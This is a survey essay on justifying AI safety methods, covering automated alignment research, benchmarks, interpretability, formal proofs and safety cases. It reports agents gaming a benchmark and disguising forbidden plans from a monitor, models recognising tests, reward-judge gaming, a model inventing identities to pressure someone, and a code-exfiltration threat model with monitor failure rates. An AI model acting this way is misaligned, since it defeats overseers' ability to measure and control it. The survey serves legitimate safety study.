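Training methods can also be tested on known problems, if researchers agree on how to measure the misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten such failures in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

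For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods and tested them, sharing their results as they went. Each attempt trained for about half an hour on a single processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. A method was disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

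Chen and colleagues designed a severe test. If agents try about 150 methods and report the best score, some of that score is luck, so the researchers held back one benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. But the researchers also used this benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so this choice could also have favoured a lucky method. They then put the chosen methods through an automated audit that had played no part in the selection, and the methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, their results did not carry over to others.

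The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try repeatedly. The result mainly shows that trial and error works very well when a computer can score each attempt.

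Testing on problems with known answers also gives the agents a reason to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. In 26 of the flagged attempts, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Someone would have to plant cheats to measure how many it misses.

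In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data raised the early version's score on the automated audit to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

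### When only experts can supply the answer

Much of safety research has no score to improve. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists audits of planted flaws and resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks that anyone can score, but thinks it is much harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks people can't easily check, AIs doing research may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if the AIs are trying their best. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next model.

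One such task is choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

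The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the answers, and nearly all the others scored close to chance. A model that guesses at random on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if they had all guessed, there would have been roughly a two-in-five chance that the best reached about 60%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that its score wasn't just luck.

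Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though both were among the best models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

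But a low score on *TASTE* doesn't prove that a model has poor judgment, because the answers are only opinions. Nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which were worth doing. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the humans or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. This is almost exactly the regress Collins described. To find out whether a model judges research well, we need to know which research is good, and our only way to find out is to ask judges whose reliability is also in question.

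*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' judgements of whether research proposals are sound with experts' judgements. Its results show that instructions that help a model recognise weak proposals can also make it reject more sound ones. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but recognised only 5.4% of the weak ones. When told to be harsher, it recognised 55.6% of the weak ones but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. Measuring accuracy on the sound proposals alone would have given the model a perfect score under the ordinary instructions.

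### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw in a model by training it briefly on one subject, which leaves traces in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 of these deliberately flawed models, called model organisms, with the models they came from. The differences in internal activity revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims and would leave fainter, more scattered ones. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated training material as possible while making sure that the flaw survives.

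Planted flaws could make auditing methods look better than they are, especially methods that read a model's internal activity. They could also make methods look worse. AuditBench trained its models specifically to resist questioning, whereas a flaw that arises by accident may lack that defence. Some natural flaws, such as flattery, are visible in everyday conversations.

AuditBench allows a rough test of how much it matters whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Auditors' average success rate at finding the same 14 behaviours was 22% when researchers planted them one way and 51% when they used another. A natural flaw differs from both kinds of planted flaw at least as much as they differ from each other, so its detection rate could easily fall outside that range.

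Developers can also test a method on natural flaws that have already been found. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught them. A laboratory could similarly run its audits on every old model that turned out to have a serious flaw. These flaws would be more realistic than planted ones, but they would include only those that somebody noticed. Auditors would do best to use both kinds, and to plant flaws in as many different ways as they can, as *AuditBench* recommends.

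### A cardiac drug trial in which the measured sign misled

How closely the test resembles the real problem matters for training methods too, and medicine has a famous example of what can go wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts often produced extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively. The evidence about the beats was good, so many doctors plausibly inferred that such drugs would prevent deaths, and prescribed them.

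The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this inference. Patients entered the main comparison only after a drug had been shown to suppress their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded by that measure. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published by Echt, Liebson and colleagues in 1991, reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died this way, compared with 16 taking the placebo.

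The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients. But a sign can predict harm without causing it, and a treatment that removes the sign may do harm in another way. A benchmark for deception could mislead developers in the same way. Models that lie on it may be more likely to lie in real use, but training that reduces lying on the benchmark might teach a model to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught.

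Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark and separate audit make this less likely, because a method would have to improve several different signs without improving the underlying behaviour. But they still measure only signs of that behaviour. The CAST investigators discovered the harm by counting deaths, which are hard to overlook, in two groups that differed only in treatment. A laboratory that gives every copy of its model the same honesty training has no untreated group for comparison, and it cannot count the lies nobody detects, which are the ones it most needs to count.

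## Relying on an explanation or a proof of why a method works

A laboratory that can't count the lies it misses might still have grounds for trusting its honesty training if it understood why the training works. Engineers rely on this kind of understanding when they open a new bridge, which people cross without worrying on the first day even though it has no track record.

### Why people trust a new bridge

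An engineer can calculate whether a steel rod is strong enough to hold up part of a bridge deck. Ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently at a pull of about 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a rod with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres can take about 250,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 tonnes. If the heaviest traffic would put 10 tonnes on the rod, the engineer knows it will hold, although nobody has ever hung anything from it.

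The engineer still relies on a record, because the figure of 250 comes from pulling steel samples apart in testing machines. This record of steel is much longer than any record of bridges. A theory of forces lets the engineer apply that evidence to a structure nobody has tried. This fits Laudan's view that accepted theories can support a method.

The theory has to include every force that matters. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made its deck unusually narrow and light, relying on a theory that had worked on several large suspension bridges. They treated the wind as a steady sideways push. On a deck this flexible, the wind could also start a twisting motion that reinforced itself, and in November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour tore it apart. The theory had worked on heavier bridges, where the missing force hardly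 mattered.

### The argument over mechanisms in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have argued for years about how much an explanation should count. In a 2007 paper, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a causal claim, scientists normally need both statistical evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism by which it could do so. A correlation alone might be due to chance or a third factor. Scientists also need the statistical evidence because a mechanism might be too weak to matter, or another mechanism might cancel it out.

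Defenders of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity clinic. In 1847 he made his colleagues wash their hands in chlorinated lime after dissecting corpses, and the share of mothers who died fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, partly because no accepted theory told them how traces from a corpse could cause a fever. The germ theory of disease supplied a mechanism decades later. The case fits the thesis well as a description of how doctors reason, but the thesis is more troubling as advice, since washing hands took little effort and women died while doctors waited for a theory. Defenders can reply that the thesis concerns what people should regard as established, and that people may act before a claim is established.

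The movement for evidence-based medicine, which took its name in the early 1990s, ranks clinical trials well above reasoning from mechanisms. Its supporters cite many plausible mechanisms that misled doctors, including the one behind the heart drugs in CAST. Another comes from Benjamin Spock's bestselling guide for parents, which from the 1950s advised them to put babies to sleep on their fronts because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the available evidence showed this by 1970, and that acting on it then might have prevented at least 50,000 deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

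Critics also point to treatments that doctors rightly accepted without knowing how they worked. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about the mechanism. Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that the thesis requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This answers the objection but weakens the thesis considerably, because a large and careful trial is itself evidence that some mechanism is at work.

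The philosopher Jeremy Howick takes a middle position. He thinks reasoning from a mechanism can support a treatment if doctors know every step from treatment to outcome and have allowed for other effects along the way. Spock's reasoning had only one step, and nobody had checked how else sleeping on the front affected babies.

Mechanisms are most useful for deciding whether a result carries over to a new setting, which is the main uncertainty about the record of AI safety methods. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but seldom in mice. Counting species can't settle which result applies to people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes how toxicologists compared the way rats, mice and humans break the poison down, and found that humans resemble rats at the step where rats and mice differ. Researchers making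 this comparison need to know only the steps at which a difference is likely. If they had to know the whole mechanism in humans, the animal studies would be pointless.

To predict by the same comparison whether honesty training will work on the next model, we would need to know which step in the current model's processing the training changes and whether the next model has that step too.

### What researchers know about why training works

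Part of the mechanism of training on human feedback is simple mathematics. Suppose a reward model scores each answer, and training aims for high scores while applying a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best possible result under these rules gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/β).

Suppose a model flatters the user 80% of the time before training and is honest 20% of the time, so the odds of honesty are 1 to 4. If β is 1 and the reward model scores the honest answer 2 points higher, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model becomes honest 65% of the time. If the reward model instead scores flattery 2 points higher, honesty drops to about 3%.

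Feedback makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever qualities raise the score. The same reasoning applies to written principles, where a model scores answers by judging which one fits a principle better. It also explains why OpenAI's model wrote false word counts after its sentences, since the weak judge gave those sentences higher scores.

Real training only approximates this result, and the formula applies to one prompt at a time. It doesn't determine what the model will do with a prompt unlike those in its training. A model that tries to be honest and a model that writes whatever its judge will accept could give identical answers throughout training, and the formula would describe both equally well. They would differ once the judge could no longer tell whether an answer was honest, which is when people would most want to rely on the method. The part of the mechanism that is understood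 therefore explains the method's record so far, but gives little help in predicting how the method will perform in new situations.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might supply the missing part. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the state. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. Anyone estimating how often an unsafe model would pass a test needs to know when the model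 recognizes one.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, so the tool still needs its own track record.

Examining a model's internals can also distinguish between two explanations for the same behaviour. Some developers train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then test whether the models still answer questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models treated in this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that has lost the knowledge and a model that withholds it may do equally badly on a test. But we should expect the second to be easier to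 make dangerous again, so understanding the mechanism helps a developer judge whether the model will stay safe, which the test score alone can't show.

### The 2026 findings on single neurons

The natural place to look for a mechanism is the neuron, a unit that computes one number for each piece of text and adds to the model's running state in proportion to that number. For years, most researchers thought single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be worth studying. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers instead trained a second network to separate these mixed responses, and studied that network rather than the original neurons.

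In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this had been a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that split each neuron into two halves, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks better tools and newer models explain the difference.

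Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which could reasonably be counted as one job or three.

Other groups have reached compatible results with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from the untangling networks (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Some neurons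 seem to respond to unrelated concepts until one looks at their output. For example, one neuron becomes active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what activates them. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The second result is more impressive, because a vague description would probably not have led them to such extreme cases.

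As with audits, false alarms could still outnumber correct detections. If a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000 and a judge is wrong 5% of the time, the neuron will respond to only about 2% of the passages the judge flags.

Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so at any moment the model depends mostly on a small share of its neurons. But these figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of anything a larger model does would therefore involve many more neurons.

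The unexplained part of a model matters more for safety than its size suggests. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and some behaviour depends on 100 neurons picked at random, there is only about a 5% chance that researchers understand all 100. Even if they understand each neuron, they may not understand the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these mostly represent related concepts, and honesty presumably involves more neurons than a single fact does.

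*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how far the findings apply to laboratories' private models, although at least some of the work probably transfers.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which has the best access to such models, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. For the near term, it now gives priority to monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. This is a sensible use of the tools, but it means that developers will be deciding about the next few models with partial explanations at best.

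### Building systems that nobody fully understands

Developers admit that they understand little about how their models work. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* says that "nobody understands how large language models work". Anthropic's 2023 *decomposing language models into understandable components* says that people know exactly what arithmetic a trained network does, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify a model as safe. The findings on neurons have since narrowed that gap but not closed it.

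In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) says this makes the prospects for controlling AI smarter than people quite poor. He argues that without a mature science, regulators can't tell real solutions from fake ones. One company will say that its model rarely uses bad words, another will say that its tests show no ability to deceive, and officials will have no theory for judging between them. He also expects that the understanding needed to make AI safer will make it more capable first.

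His standard for real understanding is demanding but useful. Researchers would have to write small programs by hand that do what a network learned to do, and they would also have to predict a model's strange failures before seeing them. The text that Tigges and colleagues wrote to activate neurons is a modest success of this kind. But nobody predicted that Mythos 5 would invent false identities to pressure a stranger into accepting its code.

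One reader replied to Soares that the history of flight supports the opposite view. The Wright brothers started from the published theory of their day, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data with gliders. They worked out how to steer once they had a glider good enough to practise on. People who had insisted on a theory of control first would have made no progress. Similarly, surgeons learned to use anaesthetics safely long before anyone could explain how they worked.

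The reply is convincing about most of AI development, where people can fail and try again. It doesn't apply to the cases that worry Soares, in which the first serious failure can't be undone. He doesn't think relying on a theory would be safe in those cases either. Newton's mechanics had made a great many correct predictions, but it still goes wrong at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury. A theory of how AI systems think could fail in the same way when first applied to a system with real power. Soares advises staying close to what the theory has already covered, as engineers do when they use Newton's mechanics to put a satellite into orbit.

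### What a proof about software guarantees

A mathematical proof seems to avoid these worries because it covers cases nobody has tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

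The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the property each test checked into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and a small, trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step. A flawed or dishonest proof would fail this check, so people don't have to trust Claude. This advantage is rare in AI safety, where much of the evidence comes from systems whose honesty is in doubt.

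EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a proof that a program started from a specified entry point will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 MB. It will not crash, misuse memory or fail any of the checks that programmers wrote into it. The proof assumes that the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that the machine behaves like the mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

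That is a very strong guarantee within its limits. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them. But a program that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the property. The proof also doesn't rule out faults in the library that a program could reach from somewhere else. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the guarantee covers only the repaired version.

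OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. It lists several risks outside the formal model, including faulty hardware behavior. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of data can change the data in the next row, which no proof about an ideal processor would reveal.

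In another experiment from the same report, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof did not show that the description itself was accurate, so researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases.

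Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now generally the case. AI has made proofs easy to produce, so the hard part is stating the right property and modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells this service, but their point is still valid. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but doesn't become much more confident in a system on hearing that it is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the term.

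Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was counting how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. There are at least two partial counts. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues searched for bugs in programs that translate C into machine code, and reported more than 325. One of these programs, CompCert, came with a proof covering most of its work. They found a few faults in its unproved parts but no wrong translation in the proved part, after six years of computing time. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that spread work over many computers and found 16 bugs. These bugs were in the assumptions about the systems' surroundings, such as how the network or operating system behaves, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

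This is a short record, but it is encouraging about proofs and gives engineers a good idea of where to look for mistakes.

### The proposal for AI with guaranteed safety

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks themselves, for small networks with simple jobs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions, whose networks had 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" always stays on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Engineers can state exactly what the network should do because five numbers, such as distance and speed, describe the whole situation. Nobody can yet specify honesty in a chatbot this exactly.

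David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that doesn't require a proof about everything that happens inside an AI system. It uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which has to prove that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm. In one version, a powerful AI proposes a plan, such as one for running a power grid, and a simpler program lets it act only if the plan comes with a valid proof. The AI doesn't need to be trustworthy, just as Claude didn't need to be when it wrote proofs for Rocq.

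Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers can model a bridge or a processor fairly well, but proving that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists, and accurate measurements of the bodies in question. He doubted that AI would soon provide either.

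Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer to this. A world model can include uncertainty, and a verifier can check that an action is safe under every possibility the model allows. But no action would pass if the model allowed every possibility, and the proof gives no protection against possibilities the model omits. The engineers at Tacoma Narrows could have proved their bridge safe in a model that included the wind's push but not the oscillation it could cause.

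Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme around the proposal, with Dalrymple as its director. The libraries that Claude verified show that AI can now produce proofs on a scale that few people expected in 2024. This advances the verifier much more than the world model, because a proof checker can check whether a conclusion follows from a description of the world, but not whether the description is true.

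As with Strigini's airliner certificates, nearly all the remaining risk may come from the chance that the specification or the world model is wrong, and a stricter proof would hardly reduce it. The system's users would instead have to compare the world model's predictions with what happens in conditions like those in which the system will work.

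## Borrowing safety cases and other methods from older industries

An AI laboratory that can't justify its safety methods with a long track record or a proof may be able to rely on the record of an older industry. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers have spent decades learning how to prevent disasters, and it would be wasteful for AI researchers to start from nothing.

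An older industry's experience with a safety method justifies using it in AI only if the method helped make that industry safe, rather than just being in use while other things did. AI must also resemble that industry in the respects the method depends on.

### What has to match

Toxicologists comparing rats with humans looked only at the steps where a difference was likely, and the same approach works for comparing older industries with AI. Navaie identifies several likely differences. He argues that aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours can't be used for AI alignment, because alignment researchers lack base rates, well-defined types of failure and systems whose behaviour stays stable. Advanced models may also hide their faults from testers.

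Engineers can go through an aircraft part by part and list how each part could fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Some failures of AI models are also familiar, such as giving in to jailbreaks, but researchers keep finding kinds that nobody expected. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses one of these, *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it behave badly on many unrelated subjects, which nobody would have predicted from a list of the model's parts.

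Stability is also a poor match. An airliner design stays in service for decades, while AI developers replace their best models within months.

Airlines know how many flights they make and how many end in accidents, so engineers can compare their predictions with what happens. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the risk that more capable AI will turn against human oversight. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks outside evaluators could be valuable, but worries that people already talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before anyone knows how to measure what the claims are about.

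The last condition is that nothing inside the system is working against the engineers. A language model might recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a jet engine can't do when engineers fire a dead bird into it. Aviation and nuclear engineering offer little help with this problem, but banks have long dealt with dishonest employees who know how the controls work. Many banks require two people to approve a large payment, which protects the bank as long as the two don't conspire. For this problem, AI developers would do better to borrow from security than from safety engineering.

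These mismatches matter more for some methods than for others. Estimating a failure probability requires all four conditions, but confidential incident reporting requires much less. American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a NASA-run system since 1976. Such a system works if people are willing to report and someone reads the reports and acts on them. It doesn't need a complete list of failure types, because part of its purpose is to find new ones. Its record should therefore apply fairly well to AI laboratories, except that a model may conceal its own near misses, so staff would have to find those themselves.

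### The parts of a safety case

The *safety case* is the method that AI developers have borrowed most openly. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that include machine learning. A case begins with a *claim*, such as "the system is adequately safe". This is too vague to test, so the writers divide it into smaller claims until each can rest directly on *evidence*, such as test results. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The case also includes reasons for doubt, which Bloomfield and colleagues call *defeaters*.

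Suppose a laboratory wants its staff to use a new coding agent for a month, on about 100,000 tasks. It worries that the agent might send the company's code to an outside computer. The top claim is that the chance of this happening during the month is at most one in 1,000. A small safety case might rest on three further claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Known objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send code out at most once in 10,000 tasks | The coming tasks will resemble past ones | No attempts in 50,000 earlier tasks | The agent may have noticed that staff were checking |
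| The network's gateway blocks 99% of attempts | The agent will try the same routes as expert attackers | Results of attacks by security experts | The agent may find a route the experts missed |
| A monitor stops 95% of attempts that pass the gateway | Real attempts will resemble staged ones | Results on staged attempts | The monitor may share the agent's blind spots |

Together, these claims don't establish the top claim. The evidence for the first is strong if the argument holds, since an agent that made one attempt in 10,000 tasks would have less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 without an attempt. But at the permitted rates, we should expect 10 attempts a month, of which 0.1 would pass the gateway and 0.005 would also escape the monitor. The chance of a leak is about one in 200, five times the limit. The laboratory could meet the limit by allowing only 20,000 tasks a month.

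The small case also needs what Bloomfield and colleagues call a *side claim*, which justifies the step from the smaller claims to the larger one. Here, the side claim would be that code can get out only through the gateway. If employees can copy the agent's work onto their own laptops, the code could leak even if all three claims in the table were true.

Defeaters come in two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent contacted an outside computer. An *undercutting* defeater is only a reason to doubt the support for the claim. For example, if staff discover that the logs omit all weekend tasks, the agent may still be well behaved, but the evidence for this is weaker. Answering a defeater usually requires new claims and evidence, so a safety case grows as people criticise it.

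*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents this openness to criticism as one of the main benefits of safety cases. An explicit argument makes it easier for developers and outsiders to spot flaws in a risk assessment. Someone who read only the three test results for the coding agent might well have approved the full month.

### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt the method to advanced AI. It proposes that developers first describe the whole system they want to use, including its monitors and human staff, and list the outcomes they must prevent. They then justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, and assess what harm each part could do alone and then what harm the parts could do together. An assessor might accept the case if the estimated chance of a catastrophe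 is below, say, 0.1%.

The last step is easy to neglect. In AISI's security exercise of July 2026, one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, which an assessment of a single agent would have missed.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. The simplest, *inability*, is that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Testers think of ways it might cause one and design easier tasks that any AI capable of carrying out those plans could do. They then train the AI to do those tasks. If it still fails, it presumably couldn't carry out the plans either. The weakness is that the testers have to be about as good at inventing dangerous plans as the people or AIs who might carry them out.

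In an argument from *control*, developers accept that the AI could do great harm if left alone but claim that their safeguards would prevent this. In an argument from *trustworthiness*, they claim that the AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. In the fourth kind, *deference*, they rely on the judgment of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as AI became more capable.

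Control seems the most suitable of these for a field with little history. It assumes that the AI is trying its best to cause harm, so it needs no record of good behaviour. The coding agent's case relied on control for its second and third claims but on trustworthiness for its first. Trustworthiness needs evidence that the model will go on behaving well in conditions the tests didn't cover, and a short record can't provide that evidence. Deference needs a record of good judgment from the advisers, and the best model in the *TASTE* study agreed with experts about safety proposals only 60% of the time.

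Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three. Arguments based on monitoring the AI and on reading the reasoning it writes out were among the best. Two years later, the one based on written reasoning looks weaker, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

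### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case without much of the practice. They point out that both Clymer and colleagues and *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommend the method on the grounds that other dangerous industries use it. If AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience no longer supports the researchers' use of the method.

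Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and revise it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because its designers made careful decisions that reduced the chance of harm, and tests are only one check on those decisions. Safety cases for AI have mostly been arguments that a finished model is safe to release because testers couldn't find anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to also record what they did at each stage to reduce a danger, what danger remained, and who accepted it. For example, a developer might filter information about weapons out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and document the ways people could still get round the refusals.

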